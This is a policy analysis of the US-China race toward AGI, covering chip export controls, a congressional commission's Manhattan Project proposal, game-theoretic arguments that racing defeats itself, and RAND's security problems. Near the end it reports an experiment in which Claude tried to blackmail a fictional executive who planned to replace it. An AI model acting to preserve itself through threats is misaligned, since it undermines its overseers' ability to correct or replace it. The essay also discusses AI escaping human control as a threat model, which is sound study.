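Amodei and Pottinger base their case for a lead on chips. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), published in the Wall Street Journal two weeks before Trump's second inauguration, they urged him to tighten the export controls that had begun in his first term. They argued that China could not make enough good chips of its own. They cited the head of a leading Chinese AI firm, who had called the chip embargo his main obstacle, and the head of ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, who expected the restrictions to leave China 10 to 15 years behind.

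Chinese companies were getting around the controls by using shell companies to set up data centers in other countries. Amodei and Pottinger wanted Washington to track chip exports and to supply chips to such countries only if they promised not to help China's AI efforts and their data centers met security standards that outsiders could verify. The largest data centers would stay in the United States and its closest partner countries. Amodei and Pottinger also wanted the government to assess how AI systems might threaten national security.

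Their proposal would widen the American lead mainly by slowing China, so it does not require American laboratories to take more risks. A government that put winning above everything else would also cut testing time whenever a rival came close. Anthropic took the same combined approach two months later, when it asked the White House both to tighten chip controls and to oversee the testing of models for national security risks, as Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls, because they would hold back Chinese firms it competes with.

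Others with security backgrounds have argued for a lead without asking for a crash program:

- Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology policy on Biden's National Security Council before joining Anthropic, told the Senate in December 2025 that Biden had not acted decisively or fast enough to extend America's lead. Chhabra's testimony (2025) made access to advanced chips its central point.
- Egan, Scharre and Chilukuri (2025), in *As Trump Reshapes AI Policy*, wanted faster construction of data centers and power plants, along with work with companies on risk.
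- Robert O'Brien, Trump's former national security adviser, was concerned with markets. *America Cannot Surrender Its AI Dominance* (2025), from his firm American Global Strategies, warned that China wanted the rest of the world to depend on Huawei's AI technology, as it had tried to do with 5G telephone networks. That is a reason to sell more American technology abroad, and it would apply even if nobody ever built AGI.

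Aschenbrenner's position falls between wanting America to stay ahead and wanting it to race at any cost. He wants a lead partly so that America has time to pause, but he expects the country to abandon caution if its lead shrinks to a couple of months. How cautious his policy is therefore depends on how far behind China is.

### From a better model to military power

The Gulf War comparison leaves out the work of turning designs into weapons. The coalition had spent decades building its weapons and training people to use them, while a country with superintelligence would at first have only designs and would still need factories, materials and tests. Aschenbrenner expects AI to solve robotics and then build factories very quickly, but he acknowledges that unknown frictions could slow this down.

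Nuclear weapons make the problem harder. He cites Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, in which defenders reportedly stopped 99 percent of about 300 missiles, as evidence that technology can defeat missiles. At that rate, however, three of 300 nuclear warheads would still get through and explode. He answers that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile, and that swarms of tiny drones could find and sabotage the weapons before launch.

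His best reply is that hacking needs no factories, so the first superintelligent systems might disable a rival's armed forces from a data center within months, before anyone had built a new weapon. This is the most plausible way for a short lead to become decisive, but the attack would have to stop nearly every weapon the rival could fire back, and the attacker could not rehearse it. Amodei and Pottinger avoid most of these difficulties because they claim only a lasting economic and military edge. Such an edge would justify export controls more easily than it would justify accepting a risk of catastrophe.

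### Theft and imitation

A lead in AGI gives the United States little advantage if a rival can copy the technology. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (AI Frontiers) notes that anyone with unrestricted access to a model's weights could easily copy them, even though the files are huge. *America's Superintelligence Project* asserts that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. War on the Rocks (2025) describes an attack in which hackers work out the structure of a small AI model from its hardware's power use alone.

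Aschenbrenner agrees that theft could erase the lead, so he wants to lock down the laboratories. He points out that trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation, and he estimates that only dozens of people at a laboratory need the details of any given breakthrough. But RAND found such secrets much harder to contain than model weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads.

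A rival can also catch up without breaking in, by doing its own research or by training a model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivaled leading American ones at much lower cost. Amodei replied that it came close to American models seven to ten months older, according to Kowatek's *Anthropic's CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*. McKay's *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls* reports that he also argued DeepSeek had obtained tens of thousands of advanced chips before the US tightened its export rules.

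Hawks can also reply that a country that steals a model still needs chips to run it. Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion takes tens of millions of chips, and a country with far fewer could run far fewer automated researchers. Amodei and Pottinger thought China would need years, if not decades, to catch up in chips. If so, stealing a model would hurt America less than Aschenbrenner fears. But Aschenbrenner can't rely on this argument himself, because he thought China's existing chip technology was good enough and that China might build more power plants and data centers than America. In that case, chip controls would protect America's lead less than Amodei and Pottinger hope.

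### Whether anyone would spend the lead

The claim that a lead will give time for safety work has the least evidence. The nearest test so far involved a company, OpenAI, which publicly committed a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team while it was ahead of its competitors. OpenAI dissolved the team weeks before Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, and Dubach considers the commitment effectively void.

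Aschenbrenner can reply that this supports his case for a government project. A government in charge of every American laboratory could use the country's lead over China to pause, which no single company can do because it may lose to a domestic competitor. Officials would still have to choose to pause. Aschenbrenner imagines them weighing a three-month delay over ambiguous safety results when intelligence arrives that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. In that situation, they would not know how much of their lead was left.

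His own view that a few months can decide who dominates the world makes the choice harder, because a six-month pause would then sacrifice a great deal. He would answer that a country two years ahead could pause for six months and still be 18 months in front. But Amodei estimated that DeepSeek was seven to ten months behind in early 2025, and in 2026 the writer of the two-year scorecard, commenting on Harris, put the best Chinese open models three to six months behind. A six-month pause could use up all of a lead that size.

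## November 2024: A congressional commission calls for a Manhattan Project for AGI

On November 19, 2024, three days after Biden and Xi met in Lima, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) called on Congress to create and pay for a program, modeled on the Manhattan Project, that would race to build AGI. Aschenbrenner had expected the U.S. government to take charge of AGI only after a scare, but the Commission advised Congress to start at once. The proposal was first among the ten recommendations that the Commission considered most important.

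The recommendation includes two specific steps for Congress. The first is to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with corresponding funding, for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The second is to direct the secretary of defense to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a "DX Rating", the Pentagon's highest priority. The recommendation sets no budget or deadline, puts no department in charge, and does not mention protecting the laboratories from spies, which Aschenbrenner had considered the most urgent task.

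It is also unclear how anyone would know that the program had succeeded. The Manhattan Project's scientists could test their bomb in the desert, but the Commission proposed no equivalent test for AGI. Its definition of AGI described a system that many writers would call superintelligence. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, quoted a different version of the definition, in which AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds instead of surpassing them.

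### What the two instruments would do

Congress normally funds agencies one year at a time, and the law forbids officials to promise money that Congress has not granted. Multiyear contracts are an exception. They let an agency commit to buying something for several years, usually no more than five, but the agency must compensate the seller if it cancels early. The Navy buys submarines this way because shipyards are reluctant to hire welders and order steel for a submarine that next year's budget may not fund.

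An AI company with such a contract could borrow more easily to build a data center or a power plant, since it could show lenders that it would still have a customer in five years. Congress usually approves large multiyear defense contracts one by one. "Broad" authority would presumably let officials sign many of them without asking Congress to approve each one.

The leading companies may not have needed the help. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together spent more than $200 billion on capital investment in 2024, much of it on data centers. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion in today's money. The government could still have used contracts to get things that private investors don't ask for, such as tighter security or early access for the military, but the Commission attached no such conditions.

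DX is the higher of two priority ratings that the government can give an order under the Defense Production Act of 1950. A company that receives a rated order must generally accept it, move it ahead of other customers' orders, and pass the rating on to its suppliers. Most military orders carry the lower rating, DO. The Pentagon reserves DX for a small number of programs, such as nuclear missiles and the submarines that carry them. In 2007, Secretary of Defense Robert Gates gave it to armored trucks that protected troops in Iraq from roadside bombs.

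A DX rating for AI would give the program's contractors priority over ordinary businesses and most weapons makers when buying chips, memory and electrical transformers. But a rating adds no factories, so filling their orders sooner would delay others. It also binds only American suppliers. Washington could order Nvidia to serve the program first, but it could not compel TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's best chips, to do the same.

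Gates's trucks were a single program with a known list of parts, whereas an "ecosystem" could include almost anything that goes into a data center. If most of the buyers in a shortage hold the top rating, it no longer determines who is supplied first. The Commission wanted Congress to order the rating, although the secretary of defense could have assigned it without new legislation.

### Manhattan or Apollo

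Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised Palantir's chief executive, argued to Reuters on the day the report came out that countries that are first to exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the Commission stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategies. Helberg did suggest simpler permits for data centers, according to *Congressional Commission Recommends Manhattan Project Initiative for AGI*. That would speed up construction even without a government program.

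The idea seems to have come from another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, a former national security aide to the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer. In a February 2025 interview with Axios, he recalled that he had "put this idea on the table" with his colleagues. He said the program would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the Commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He added that the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project had both consisted of contracts with industry.

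He was right that both relied on contractors. DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, and the University of California managed Los Alamos. But the Army commanded the Manhattan Project, and the government owned the plants and everything they produced. Officers censored the scientists' mail, and most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing what it was for. The Commission proposed none of this, and under its recommendation the companies would apparently keep their laboratories and models.

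Apollo is the closer match, since its goal and budget were public and most of the money went to private firms. But Kuiken's plan had no equivalent of NASA, which designed and flew the missions and answered for the deaths of three astronauts in 1967.

Calling the effort a Manhattan Project could affect how other countries reacted, because the original produced a weapon that the United States used within weeks of the first test. The Soviet Union was no less safe for losing the race to the Moon, but a Chinese official who read the recommendation had little reason to assume that the Commission had a peaceful program like Apollo in mind. In March 2025, Eric Schmidt and two co-authors objected that rivals would try to sabotage a Manhattan Project for AGI.

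The wartime project also began as a race against a country that turned out not to be racing. Scientists urged Roosevelt to start it because they feared Germany would build an atomic bomb. By late 1944, American investigators in Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the work continued.

### The evidence that China was racing

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, wrote on the day of publication that the Commission was calling for a militarized race on "threadbare" evidence. The Commission's executive summary largely supports his criticism. Its account of the emerging technologies chapter never mentions AGI. The commissioners found that the United States led in AI models and total computing power, and that it and its partners had the advantage in advanced chips. They judged that the United States and China each had some advantages in data. China was investing heavily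 and advancing fast, with "mixed success". The military uses they listed for Chinese AI, none of which requires AGI, were uncrewed vehicles, data processing, decision-making and "cognitive warfare", which means influencing how an enemy thinks.

The Commission relied instead on a general argument about going first. According to USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter behind the recommendation, the country that leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power in its favor, especially where there are first-mover advantages. This argument also applies to quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries, which the chapter covers too, so it doesn't explain why AGI in particular needs a Manhattan Project. To single out AGI, the Commission needed to show that the first country to build it would stay ahead and that China was trying to build it, but the summary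 contains no argument for either.

The Commission held six public hearings that year and heard 59 witnesses. Helberg and Michael Wessel chaired the February 1, 2024 hearing on new technologies, whose record is USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). A witness from CSET, a Georgetown University center that studies technology and security, described the testimony as a review of Chinese investment in AI, the institutions behind its commercial development, and the rules that govern it. These topics help in judging the strength of China's AI industry, but a strong industry does not by itself show a national drive for AGI.

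There may be better evidence that the public can't see. The Commission also received classified briefings from the intelligence agencies, and it puts some of what it learns in a classified annex. But Kuiken's account of his reasoning makes it less likely that the recommendation depended on a secret finding. He told his colleagues to assume that they could be surprised at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than anyone had thought.

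This argument for precaution has some force, because a government that waits for proof of a secret program may get it too late. But the same reasoning would justify a crash program in any field where China might be hiding something, and it ignores the possibility that an American program would cause the Chinese one. It is a better argument for more spying on Chinese laboratories, which would reduce the uncertainty and cost much less.

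DeepSeek's release of its model two months after the report made Kuiken's warning about surprise look sensible. It supported his program less well, because if a rival can catch up so cheaply, being first may not be valuable for long. Randall Schriver, the Commission's vice chair at the time and a Pentagon official in Trump's first term, told Axios that the news was well timed because the new administration was considering tighter export controls.

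### What the Commission said about control

The 2024 recommendations contain nothing about AI safety, testing AI models for danger, or alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its operators intend. The commissioners did want government auditors to investigate whether safety certificates for Chinese consumer products and medical devices were reliable.

Axios asked Kuiken and Schriver how the Commission had weighed the danger that people could lose control of AGI. Kuiken replied that most people would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government. He added that there were "definitely risks along the way" that the country would have to confront. Schriver thought the administration was not completely averse to regulating AI as events unfolded. He would worry more if Americans were complacent while China "surged ahead".

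Kuiken addressed who should own AGI but not whether the owner could control it. If the owner could not, the nationality of the laboratory would matter much less. Both he and Aschenbrenner also put off safety until the race was under way. Aschenbrenner himself feared that a government with a narrow lead would abandon safety at that stage. He did explain how a lead might allow time for a pause, but the Commission's program had no provision for one.

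### The program disappears from the list

The Commission reports every November, so its later reports show whether it continued to recommend the program. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) contains the text of the 2025 recommendations, and Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarizes the 2026 recommendations.

| Report | Recommendations | Main requests on AI and chips | AGI program |
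|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 32 | Contracts and top priority for AI companies; stronger enforcement of export controls | First of ten key items |
| November 2025 | 28 | Tracking technology for exported chips; renting the best chips to foreign users through the cloud instead of selling them; a task force on robots and drones | Not in the public text |
| November 2026 | 30 | Security reviews of Chinese open-weight models; proof that chip sales to China leave enough for American needs; a national data initiative | Not in Radio Free Asia's summary |

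In 2025 the USCC's first recommendation was a new agency for "economic statecraft". It would combine the offices in the departments of Commerce, Treasury, State and Defense that license exports, enforce sanctions and protect military technology, and it would receive live intelligence about smuggling. The USCC argued that China and Russia were getting around the existing rules because no single office was responsible for stopping them. The agency would preserve an American lead mainly by slowing China down.

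The Commission kept the idea of a national technology goal but applied it to quantum computing. It wanted "Quantum First" by 2030, with an American advantage in cryptography, drug discovery and materials science. It wrote that it "presumes" China is racing to build a quantum computer that can break codes and is probably hiding its best work. The Commission was repeating Kuiken's precautionary argument, this time openly labeling it an assumption. The argument suits quantum computing better than AGI, because mathematicians already know which codes such a machine could break and officials could check whether it worked.

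In 2025 the Commission dropped the AGI program, its most prominent proposal, from its public recommendations after a single year and gave no explanation in the list. It did not retract the proposal, and a version could be in a classified annex, where it placed one recommendation on competition in advanced technology. Schriver and Kuiken, who had defended the program, stayed on the Commission. By November 2026 they were chair and vice chair, according to USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026).

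### From AGI to factories and data

The Commission's research in 2026 suggests that its view of the competition had changed. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a March staff paper, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI in a list of key concepts, but its argument is about manufacturing. Open-weight models need less computing power to deploy, so Chinese manufacturers can install them widely and collect data from their own production lines to help improve the next systems. The paper concludes that China could gain an advantage this way even if American controls on training chips succeed.

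If that is right, winning a race to AGI would not solve the problem, at least until AGI could run factories better than China could with its industrial data. The Commission's 2024 proposal assumed the race would end, but competition over industrial data has no obvious end. A country could have the best AI models and still fall behind in robotics.

In late July 2026 commissioners went to Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou, the Commission's first visit to China in seven years. *US congressional group plans annual visits to China after trade trip* (2026) reports that they met Chinese officials, think tanks and business representatives, and that AI was among the topics. Kuiken said the Commission would try to return at least once a year. He also complained that the Chinese side had not granted many of the meetings he sought, according to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), an article based on a Reuters report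 from 观察者网, a Shanghai news site hostile to the Commission. Denis Simon, who studies Chinese technology, said in the same article that Beijing regards the Commission as a participant in American policy and sees little to gain from letting technology executives speak frankly to it.

The visit therefore gave the commission mainly contacts rather than evidence. The commission had called for a race to AGI without showing that China was racing. The trip was a chance to ask whether it was, but only the executives the commission had trouble meeting could have answered candidly.

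Three weeks later the Commission published a report on data. The report found that American AI companies had largely used up the open internet, while China was systematically gathering business and industrial records that nobody can scrape from the web. Kuiken, who had proposed the race to AGI in 2024, called a national data strategy the Commission's most important recommendation.

The Commission's annual report of November 18, 2026, has one chapter on data and another on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to models. It describes the American lead in computing power as "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls on advanced chips" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*). The Commission also found that Chinese firms were using Nvidia chips remotely, in data centers in countries such as Malaysia,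 and the Commerce Department moved to stop this the same week. On this evidence, the controls achieved much of what security hawks wanted from a crash program without requiring American laboratories to work faster.

Radio Free Asia's summary doesn't list every recommendation, so a minor one it leaves out could still refer to AGI. Each AI recommendation it reports would restrict Chinese technology, manage chip sales or organize data.

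Congress never created the program. Axios reported that in February 2025 commissioners were still presenting their report to lawmakers and officials while Congress was occupied with the budget. In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a White House program that applies AI to scientific research. His order compared it to the Manhattan Project.

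## 2025: The argument that racing defeats itself, and the officials who accept it

Two months after the Commission called for a race, Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research group, and Gideon Futerman of the University of Oxford argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that the main reason for racing is also the main reason to expect disaster. They reasoned that if superintelligence would give its owner power over every other state, rivals would have reason to attack the project, and nobody could stop the system if it escaped.

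Neither was a security official, but people with long security careers reached similar conclusions that year. A former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a former national security adviser signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, and a former Pentagon official told Congress that nobody could win a race to it.

### What the argument assumes

Katzke and Futerman do not dispute the hawks' forecast. They grant two premises and ask what would follow:

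- **The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage.** Its military power would have to jump too fast for rivals to catch up, and it would have to be able to stop a nuclear power from retaliating.
- **Governments put survival first, act rationally and understand what superintelligence could do.** A rival that did not understand this would have no reason to race, so America would have no one to beat.

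They write about superintelligence because they doubt that AGI alone would be decisive. A country might gain more by spreading AGI through its economy than by building it first. They also distinguish a race from the older American policy of staying ahead in technology generally, which they do not oppose.

On these premises a race could lead to war, because a rival about to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the project while it still could. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways this might be avoided and reject them all. China might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing. America might hide the project, but its data centers, electricity use and supply chains would probably reveal it. Or China might refrain from attacking because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that America had no time to spare for safety. Aschenbrenner's plan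 to use part of a lead for safety work therefore succeeds only if China is far behind and does nothing about it. Better security would not help much either, because stopping China from keeping pace by stealing the research would give it more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage would also make loss of control more likely. The advantage would have to come from very fast progress, because slow progress would give rivals time to copy the technology, steal it or interfere. Engineers would then face a system far more capable than any they had tested, with little time to invent new ways of controlling it. The race would also draw people and chips away from work on control.

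Winning the race could still end American democracy. The few people controlling a system that can defeat any army could also use it to seize power at home, and the public would have no say in a hurried, secret project. Rendall and colleagues make the same point against Aschenbrenner, who wanted America to win partly because he feared permanent dictatorship. Robert Maginnis, a retired Army infantry officer, has a related worry about AI in general. He fears that Americans will build "the same architecture of control" as their adversaries in the name of defeating them.

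The argument depends most on the premise that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. If superintelligence brought only faster growth and somewhat better weapons, coming second would be tolerable, a rival would have less reason to attack, and an army might still be able to stop a system that went wrong. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), a survey of security practitioners, warns that officials may mistake AI for "a decisive, war-winning weapon" in one field while dismissing it in another.

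Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, which leaves a gap in their argument. A hawk who puts the chance at one in a million can agree that losing control would be terrible and still want to race.

### A dilemma of trust

People who think a race is inevitable often treat it as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. *The Manhattan Trap* instead describes it as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers that both hold back and races only if it expects the other to race. In the paper's illustrative numbers, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same.

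This is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could hold even if inspections were far from perfect. Their result assumes that a country gains little by winning alone. A hawk would value that victory at far more than 2, and if it is worth more than 10, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma again.

Katzke and Futerman concede that a rational government might race even if it fully understood the danger. Suppose American officials see a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will go ahead. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view. Discussing whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman want an agreement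 that both sides can check, which would reduce the 20 percent chance without requiring officials to share Compton's view.

In April, Katzke and Futerman (2025) made the case to a wider public in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*. They recall that America was the only country with the atomic bomb for just four years. The arms race that followed led to the Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even.

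### When racing is the better bet

An example with illustrative numbers shows how the danger of a race and the rival's behavior combine. Winning the race with the system under control is worth +10, losing the race −10, loss of control −100, and mutual restraint 0. Let *p* be the chance that a race ends in loss of control, and *r* the chance that the rival races even if America holds back. If America races and control holds, America wins 70 percent of the time.

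A race in which control holds is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 to America on average. Including the chance of losing control, racing is worth 4(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 4 − 104*p*. If America holds back, it loses nothing unless the rival races and either wins or loses control. Restraint is therefore worth −*r*(10 + 90*p*). Racing is the better choice only when

*p* < (4 + 10*r*) / (104 − 90*r*)

| Chance that the rival races anyway | Racing beats restraint if the risk of losing control is below |
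|---|---|
| 0% | 4% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 100% | 100% |

Two officials who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about racing. If both put the risk of losing control at 20 percent, racing is the better choice for one who thinks China is more than 60 percent likely to race anyway, and restraint is better for one who thinks the chance is lower. An official who is certain that China will race has no reason to hold back at any level of danger, because China would take the same risk even if America didn't.

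That last result depends on the formula's simplifying assumption that the chance of disaster is the same whether one country races or two do. A country with nobody chasing it could be more careful. If the risk halves when only one side races, then even against a rival that is certain to race, America should race only if the risk in a two-sided race is below about 24 percent.

The formula also holds *r* fixed, although an American crash program could raise it and a credible agreement could lower it. It leaves out war and middle courses, such as keeping a lead in chips without building superintelligence. The values are open to dispute too. With *r* at 50 percent, the threshold is 15 percent. It falls to under 2 percent if loss of control counts as −1,000, and rises to 35 percent if losing to China is as bad as losing control.

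Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a fuller model that includes how far ahead the leader is. They assume racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and vary how bad each side thinks the catastrophe would be. Evenly matched rivals are the most tempted to cut corners, and both race unless they fear losing control much more than losing the race. When one side is clearly ahead, it can be rational for the leader to pause while the laggard races for a small chance to overtake, which is an awkward result for the United States. Doubt that superintelligence is possible makes a pause more attractive.

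Roussel and colleagues think the room for a stable moratorium is limited today but growing as more people fear the technology. The academic case against racing comes from a fairly small group of people. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, and a third, Leonard Dung, also wrote the paper with Rendall.

In all these models a government needs to know what its rival is doing. Katzke and Futerman use the framework that led Vaynman and Volpe to place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, but they think superintelligence is an exception. A superintelligence project would need the largest data centers, which are visible by satellite, and no economy depends on superintelligence yet because it doesn't exist. They admit this would change if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less compute. But companies also use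 huge data centers to train and run the models they sell, and satellite images don't show which purpose a data center serves.

### The call for a prohibition

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a one-sentence statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would not be lifted before there was both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The institute's own poll found that 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable.

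The signatories may not all have had the same technology in mind. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Nolan's *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* (2025) describes it as technology that could exceed the intelligence of all humanity, a much higher threshold.

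Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, signed the statement, as did Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. The release includes comments from many other signatories but none from Mullen or Rice. Their signatures show that they accept the demand, but not whether they share Katzke and Futerman's reasons for it.

Jon Wolfsthal, a former senior director at the National Security Council, wrote that until developers and their funders know that a technology smarter, faster and stronger than humanity "cannot escape human control, it must not be unleashed". Mark Beall, a former director of AI policy at the Pentagon, said that superintelligence without proper safeguards could be "the ultimate expression of human hubris".

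The statement does not say which governments should impose the prohibition, how they would enforce it, or what America should do if China refused. Its supporters also describe it differently. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The blogger Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, expected any reasonable version of the prohibition to have little effect on AI development for the next few years. He read it as ruling out only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. On that reading, a signatory could also support chip controls and the rapid development of ordinary AI, although faster progress would cause the prohibition to restrict development sooner.

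### Beall's two races

Beall had explained his reasoning in more detail four months earlier, in testimony on June 25, 2025, to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. He had helped launch the Joint AI Center at the Pentagon, which was meant to bring AI into the armed forces, and by the time he testified he was handling government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group.

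Beall (2025) told the committee in written testimony that America was in two races with China. One was for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage, and he wanted America to win it through "deregulation and acceleration". The other was toward superintelligence, which he said "cannot be won – only survived". He compared this race to the Cuban missile crisis, said that a treaty might be necessary, and favored a narrow dialogue with Beijing. He thought "maybe there could be a deal" if the two sides could find adequate means of verification.

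He was more guarded when he spoke. *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the transcript published by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, shows that his opening statement left out the line about survival and the mention of a treaty. He proposed talks only if very powerful and uncontrollable systems appeared imminent, and added, "I am not suggesting we send the Facebook friend requests at all." He asked Congress to start with a classified testing program to measure the risk of losing control. He also called chip smuggling one of the most critical national security issues of the time, and said America could keep accelerating while it slowed China down.

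Beall's two races are hard to separate because the same companies, chips and models serve both. A laboratory that automates its research to beat commercial rivals is also moving toward superintelligence. Beall didn't say where the line between them falls, though a testing program might help to find it. He said in a talk, *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, that once a superintelligence escapes "no treaty can bind it". An agreement would therefore have to take effect before anyone built the system.

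Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, went further than Beall in one respect by saying that nobody should release AGI, American or Chinese, until they know it is safe. He was preparing an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to follow human laws. The October statement would prohibit development, but his rule covers only release, and a system could escape before anyone released it. He also believed that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI".

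### What the hawks answer

Thomas Mahnken, head of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank, told the same hearing that America could fail if it gave in to its fears and slowed down "such that China overtakes us". Roussel and colleagues recount that the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected similarly to the October statement. The institute said a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive had just announced a road map to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

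Higher-ranking officials have also put winning first. Condoleezza Rice, national security adviser under George W. Bush, told Fox News in February 2025, "We absolutely have to win this race." She was speaking of frontier technologies in general, so she and Susan Rice do not necessarily disagree about superintelligence. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

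Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies in the race, accepted that advanced AI is dangerous and treated this as a reason for America to lead. He told the committee about an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail a fictional executive who planned to replace it. He said other companies' models did much the same, and added, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China." If he is right, the risk of losing control depends on who builds the system, whereas the worked example assumes the same risk for both countries. A lower American risk would strengthen the case for racing, unless the race itself raised that risk again.

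The hawks' reply is strongest against a proposal that one country stop alone, which these security professionals do not make. Beall wants America to outcompete China commercially and militarily, with verified limits only on superintelligence. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, takes a similar view of competition in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. He says he worked hard in office to keep America's lead, and he wants the two countries to "engage one another directly" about dangers such as misaligned AI. The statement that Mullen and Rice signed exempts neither country, so it is most naturally read as applying to both.

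Rendall and colleagues want some unilateral action, but only to make American AI safer. They also think joint safety research with China might succeed even if limits on development fail, because whoever reached superintelligence first would be more likely to know how to control it.

Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, is on the board of a political group that supports limits on AI. In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, Hyams (2026) argues that the United States would lose little even if it slowed down alone. He writes that Chinese companies advance largely by training on the output of American models, so they would probably slow down too, and that they own only about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. His argument works better for a short slowdown than for a long one, because Chinese companies could get close to the American level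 by copying and then try to pass it with their own research.

Neither the October statement nor Beall's written testimony explains what America should do if Beijing rejects a deal or nobody can verify one. Katzke and Futerman's model supports the hawks in that case, because in a trust dilemma a state that expects its rival to race does better by racing too.

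## 2025: RAND and CNAS ask what AGI would do to national power

Katzke and Futerman, like Aschenbrenner, start from the premise that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. Researchers at RAND began an initiative in December 2023 to study what AGI would do to national power. According to RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, the researchers disagree about when AGI will come and what it will mean, but accept AI that matches or exceeds people as technically credible. In 2025 they described five ways AGI could threaten American security, only one of which is about a rival getting a decisive weapon first.

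### RAND's five problems

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published the five problems in February 2025. Mitre had spent more than a decade at the Pentagon, where he was executive director of the 2018 National Defense Strategy. On March 25 he presented the problems to a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity. In his testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), he asked what the government would do if a leading laboratory announced that its next model could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of people, "at the touch of a button".

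The world has perhaps 30 to 50 million software developers, so the top 1 percent of them is at most half a million people. A single company would have more AI programmers of that caliber than there are human ones. Mitre expected this to upset the balance between attack and defense in computer networks, since the AI programmers could look for vulnerabilities in an enemy's systems or fix those in their own country's.

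The first problem is that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon". Mitre's example is a system so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's networks that it delivers a "splendid first cyber strike", after which the enemy cannot strike back through cyberspace. Such a weapon could upset the military balance in an important region, spread to other countries and speed up the race. But the enemy would still have its nuclear missiles, so the example falls short of the decisive advantage that Aschenbrenner described. SMA's summary of a talk Mitre gave in June 2025 adds another candidate, a tool that accurately predicts how complex situations will turn out, and notes that no such tools existed yet. (SMA is a Pentagon-supported research program.)

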